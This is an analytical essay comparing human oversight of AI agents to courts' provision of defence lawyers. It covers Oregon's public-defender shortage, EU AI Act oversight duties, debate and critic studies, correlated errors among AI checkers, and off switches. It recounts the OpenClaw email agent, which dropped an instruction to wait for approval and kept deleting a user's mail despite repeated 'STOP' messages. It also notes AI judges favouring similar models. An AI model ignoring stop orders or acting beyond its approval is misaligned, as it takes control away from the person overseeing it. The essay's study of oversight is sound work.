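A company can hold the overseer of an AI agent to a stricter test than courts apply to lawyers. It can measure in advance how many of the agent's errors the overseer catches, whereas a court usually examines a lawyer's work only after a conviction.

### When there are too few lawyers

For several years, Oregon has been unable to provide a lawyer to every defendant entitled to one under *Gideon*. Allen Roberts, who was charged with two offences involving a stolen vehicle, waited almost a year for a lawyer after his first court appearance in April 2024. In *State v. Roberts* (2026), the Oregon Supreme Court ruled that this delay had violated his rights under the state constitution. Judges must now normally dismiss the charges if a defendant entitled to a lawyer has gone without one for more than 60 days in a misdemeanour case or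 90 days in a felony case. Prosecutors can refile the charges later.

About 2,500 people were waiting for a lawyer when the court ruled in February (Wilson and Dake, *Criminal charges must be dismissed if defendant can't get a lawyer*, 2026). By July 31 the number had fallen to 1,070 (Oregon Public Defense Commission, *Commission Meeting*, 2026). Judges had dismissed 2,165 cases under the new rule, about 22% of the cases that left the waiting list in those six months. Prosecutors had refiled 451 of the dismissed cases, and in 66 of those the defendant again had no lawyer.

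Public defenders are scarce in other states too. The ABA Journal's *Criminal defendants in Oregon will have charges dismissed* describes low pay, excessive caseloads and burnout among public defenders in many states. Bartholomew (2026) reported in *2 public defense nonprofits allowed to limit caseloads, Oregon judge rules* that, two weeks after the *Roberts* ruling, a county judge in Oregon decided that lawyers at two public defence organisations did not have to accept cases beyond their capacity. The decision leaves more defendants waiting but protects those who already have a lawyer. A company with too few people to review its AI agents' work faces a similar choice between a long queue and careless approvals.

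The Oregon Supreme Court also found that long waits push defendants to give up their right to a lawyer to get their cases moving. In the shop whose agent proposes database changes, the manager may likewise switch off the approval step if proposals wait three days for the engineer, even though nothing has shown that the agent is ready to work alone.

Courts cannot always provide a lawyer. In Oregon, the law then requires the prosecution to stop, but no general rule requires a company to stop its AI agent when nobody is available to supervise the agent.

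### Human overseers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a rule. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit, so it would probably not cover the shop's database agent. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use one to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

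These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those inside other products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies access to technical standards before they have to comply.

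Even when the duties apply, no public body will have to find the overseers. A company that cannot hire a suitable person must not use the system, much as Oregon must not continue to prosecute someone who has no lawyer. The two articles also set no minimum share of dangerous actions that an overseer must stop, so it is unclear whether a trained employee who stopped only 13.6% of them, as the testers in the Claude Code trial did, would be competent enough.

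An overseer's competence is hard to guarantee when the AI system knows more than the overseer does. A lawyer nearly always knows more law than the client, but an engineer may be supervising an agent that writes better code than she does. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and weaker AI models can judge a stronger model's arguments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose 10 scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges had to pick the true statement from a pair.

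With some judges, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which could be the false one. With others, two copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, debated each other. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
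| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved after a debate but not after talking to one adviser. An engineer who asks an agent to explain its own change has only one adviser, so she might do better if a second model argued against the change.

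After the debate, people were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than they were, partly because it knew more to begin with, even though the debate seemed to make it worse. The study's title is about who improves, but a company choosing an overseer also needs to know who is right more often. The human judges were not experts in the subjects, and an engineer who knows her own database should do better than they did.

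A judge can be much weaker than the system it supervises and still be useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming problems or logic puzzles, and a weaker model decided whether each answer was right. In three of five pairs of models, the weaker model judged more accurately when a critic had also examined the answer. In one of these three pairs, the judge solved only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the model it judged solved 62.5%.

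The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two pairs, the judge tended to summarise the criticism. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so a company could add one cheaply. But Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which every method of oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger, so an overseer who is good enough now may be inadequate for next year's agent.

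### A second AI

The critic in these experiments was itself an AI, and two AI systems may make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on simple statements, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. They measured how often two models both accepted a false one. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated. The share that both accept is

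*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the shop's agent mistakes 10% of destructive database changes for safe ones, and a second model that checks its work has the same error rate. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of destructive changes get past both models, so the checker catches 90% of the agent's mistakes. But Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between models' written answers. If the two models' mistakes were that correlated, 3.25% of destructive changes would get past both, and the checker would catch about two thirds of the agent's mistakes. The correlation might be higher in practice, because a checker usually reads the other model's work instead of judging the question separately.

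Using a checker from a different family of models reduced the correlation but hardly changed how often both models were wrong. The share of false statements that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A company would probably gain more by choosing the most accurate checker, whichever family it belongs to.

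Adding more checkers also helps less than it seems to. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *r*, their votes contain about as much information as

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. On 51 of 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong together, although fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

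Panels can still be worthwhile. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, 21 AI judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was more accurate than any single judge. The shop could reasonably use several checkers, as long as it didn't count nine approvals as nine independent confirmations.

AI judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which had known answers, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. This bias has the same effect as a conflict of interest, although the judge has nothing to gain.

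Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern among more accurate models. A better checker makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes the agent also makes.

### The power to intervene

An overseer can understand what is going wrong and still be unable to stop it. Summer Yue's email agent, OpenClaw, had lost her instruction to wait for approval, and it deleted her mail as she read its messages. Screenshots described on Willison's blog show that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a note to keep going until everything old was gone.

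The OpenClaw agent stopped deleting the Meta AI director's emails only when she reached the computer it was running on and shut down all its processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it had deleted hundreds of emails by then. When she later asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction, SmarterArticles reported. This is weak evidence that the agent had the instruction in view while it was deleting, because her question had just mentioned the instruction.

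Yue's messages, like her original instruction, worked only if the agent acted on them. A judge who orders a disruptive defendant to stop doesn't need the defendant's cooperation, because officers can remove him from the courtroom. The equivalent for an agent is a control outside it, such as a button that ends its program or cancels its password. Yue had such a control at her computer but not on her phone.

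Standby counsel is often in the opposite position, able to run the defence but not allowed to take over unless the judge agrees. A company should therefore check that its overseer is allowed to stop the agent and that the stop control works. The company could have her try to stop a busy agent on a practice system, from wherever she normally is when the agent runs.

### Switching the system off

After Yue shut down the agent, nobody had to finish its work, because the old emails could stay in her inbox. Much of the work AI systems do can also wait. The shop has managed with two sets of addresses until now and can keep them for another week. The best answer to the objection that nobody stands ready to take over from an AI system is that a company may not need anyone if it can leave the work undone.

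A court has less freedom, because if the trial goes ahead, somebody has to question the witnesses and speak to the jury. A court can dismiss the case instead, as courts in Oregon have done, but the consequences can be serious. John Wentworth, president of the state's association of district attorneys, called the dismissals an "immense waste of taxpayers' money" and said that victims would lack justice. The dismissal of Roberts' case was supposed to be temporary, but the time limit for charging him had passed, so prosecutors could not refile the case.

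Stopping an AI system can also do harm. If the shop's engineer stops the agent halfway through merging the addresses, some customers may have no usable address, unless the database can undo an unfinished change. A driverless car must find somewhere safe to stop. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo cars blocked the streets while they waited for overloaded remote staff. A prescribing system might have thousands of patients who no longer have a regular doctor. If the state suspended it overnight, some of them could run out of medicine before they got an appointment.

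Switching an agent off tends to become more disruptive the longer it works well. The engineer who used to merge records by hand may leave, and the shop may not replace her. Two years later the shop can still switch the agent off, but nobody there knows how to do the job. To keep that option realistic, the shop has to keep some people who can do the work and let them practise, which reduces the savings that made the agent attractive.

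Some companies could stop safely but won't, because their competitors would continue. Stopping would certainly reduce their sales right away, while the accident it is meant to prevent may never happen. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its commitment to pause training whether or not others did. The Oregon Supreme Court could order dismissals without this pressure because no rival could take its cases. An off switch is therefore more dependable if someone outside the company can also order its use, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

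Medical law offers a model for deciding in advance who takes over. Kerr and Gruben explain in *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers* that when a patient can no longer make decisions, the law generally ranks the people who may decide instead. The list often includes someone the patient has appointed, a spouse, an adult child, a parent and a sibling. If none of them is willing, a court can appoint a stranger. The shop could write a similar list for its agent, with the engineer first, a named colleague second and an automatic shutdown last, to protect the database if neither person answers the phone at night.

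### Who has to justify the decision

A defendant has a right to represent himself, and the state must justify taking it away. If a judge isn't sure whether a defendant is too ill to represent himself, that right is a reason to let him continue. An AI agent has no right to act alone, so the same uncertainty about its fitness is a reason to keep its overseer.

How sure the shop should be depends on what it could gain or lose. Let *w* be the probability that the agent is unfit to work alone. Let *S* be the saving if the shop ends supervision and the agent turns out to be fit, and *L* the loss if it turns out to be unfit. Ending supervision is worthwhile on average only if (1 − *w*)*S* is greater than *wL*, which is the same as

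*w* < *S*/(*S* + *L*).

If the shop would save £5,000 by ending supervision but could lose £95,000 if the agent is unfit, it should end supervision only if the probability that the agent is unfit is below 5%. A judge is not allowed to reason this way about a sane defendant, because *Faretta* gives the defendant the right to represent himself even if he is almost certain to lose without a lawyer.

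Companies and users have rights too, and a government should arguably have to justify telling them how to use their own tools. The law in most places does treat them this way. California requires a permit before a company can operate a car without a driver, but a shop needs no permission to let a coding agent work on its database. The claim that a company must justify an agent's autonomy is therefore usually about what it owes the people the agent could harm, and only sometimes about a legal duty.

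This reply is strongest when users risk only what belongs to them. Yue was entitled to risk her own inbox, and Stewart's argument in *Faretta* supports that freedom because she would bear most of the loss. The freedom is hers, not the agent's, and it would not cover an inbox she managed for somebody else.

### Who pays for the mistakes

A bad defence does the most harm to the defendant who goes to prison, so nobody has more reason than he does to care about the result. Other people can suffer too. A victim may have to answer questions from the person who attacked her, and if the jury convicts an innocent man, the real offender stays free.

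A company that lets an agent work alone may pay for only part of the damage. In the example above, suppose the shop would bear £20,000 of the £95,000 loss and its customers would bear the rest, through lost orders and misdirected parcels. If the shop counts only its own share in the formula, it can end supervision when the probability that the agent is unfit is below 20%, instead of 5%. Making the shop compensate its customers in full would bring the limit back to 5%, as long as the customers could prove what caused their losses and the shop could afford to pay.

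An appointed lawyer works for the person who will suffer if the defence goes badly, whereas the engineer works for the shop, which saves money when she approves changes quickly. She owes the customers no professional duty like the one a lawyer owes a client. An outside reviewer with a duty to the customers would be closer to appointed counsel.

Doctronic's pilot in Utah already includes an independent overseer, the pharmacist, who is licensed, has a professional duty to the patient and can say no. But pharmacy records are often incomplete, so the pharmacist may not know when to do so.
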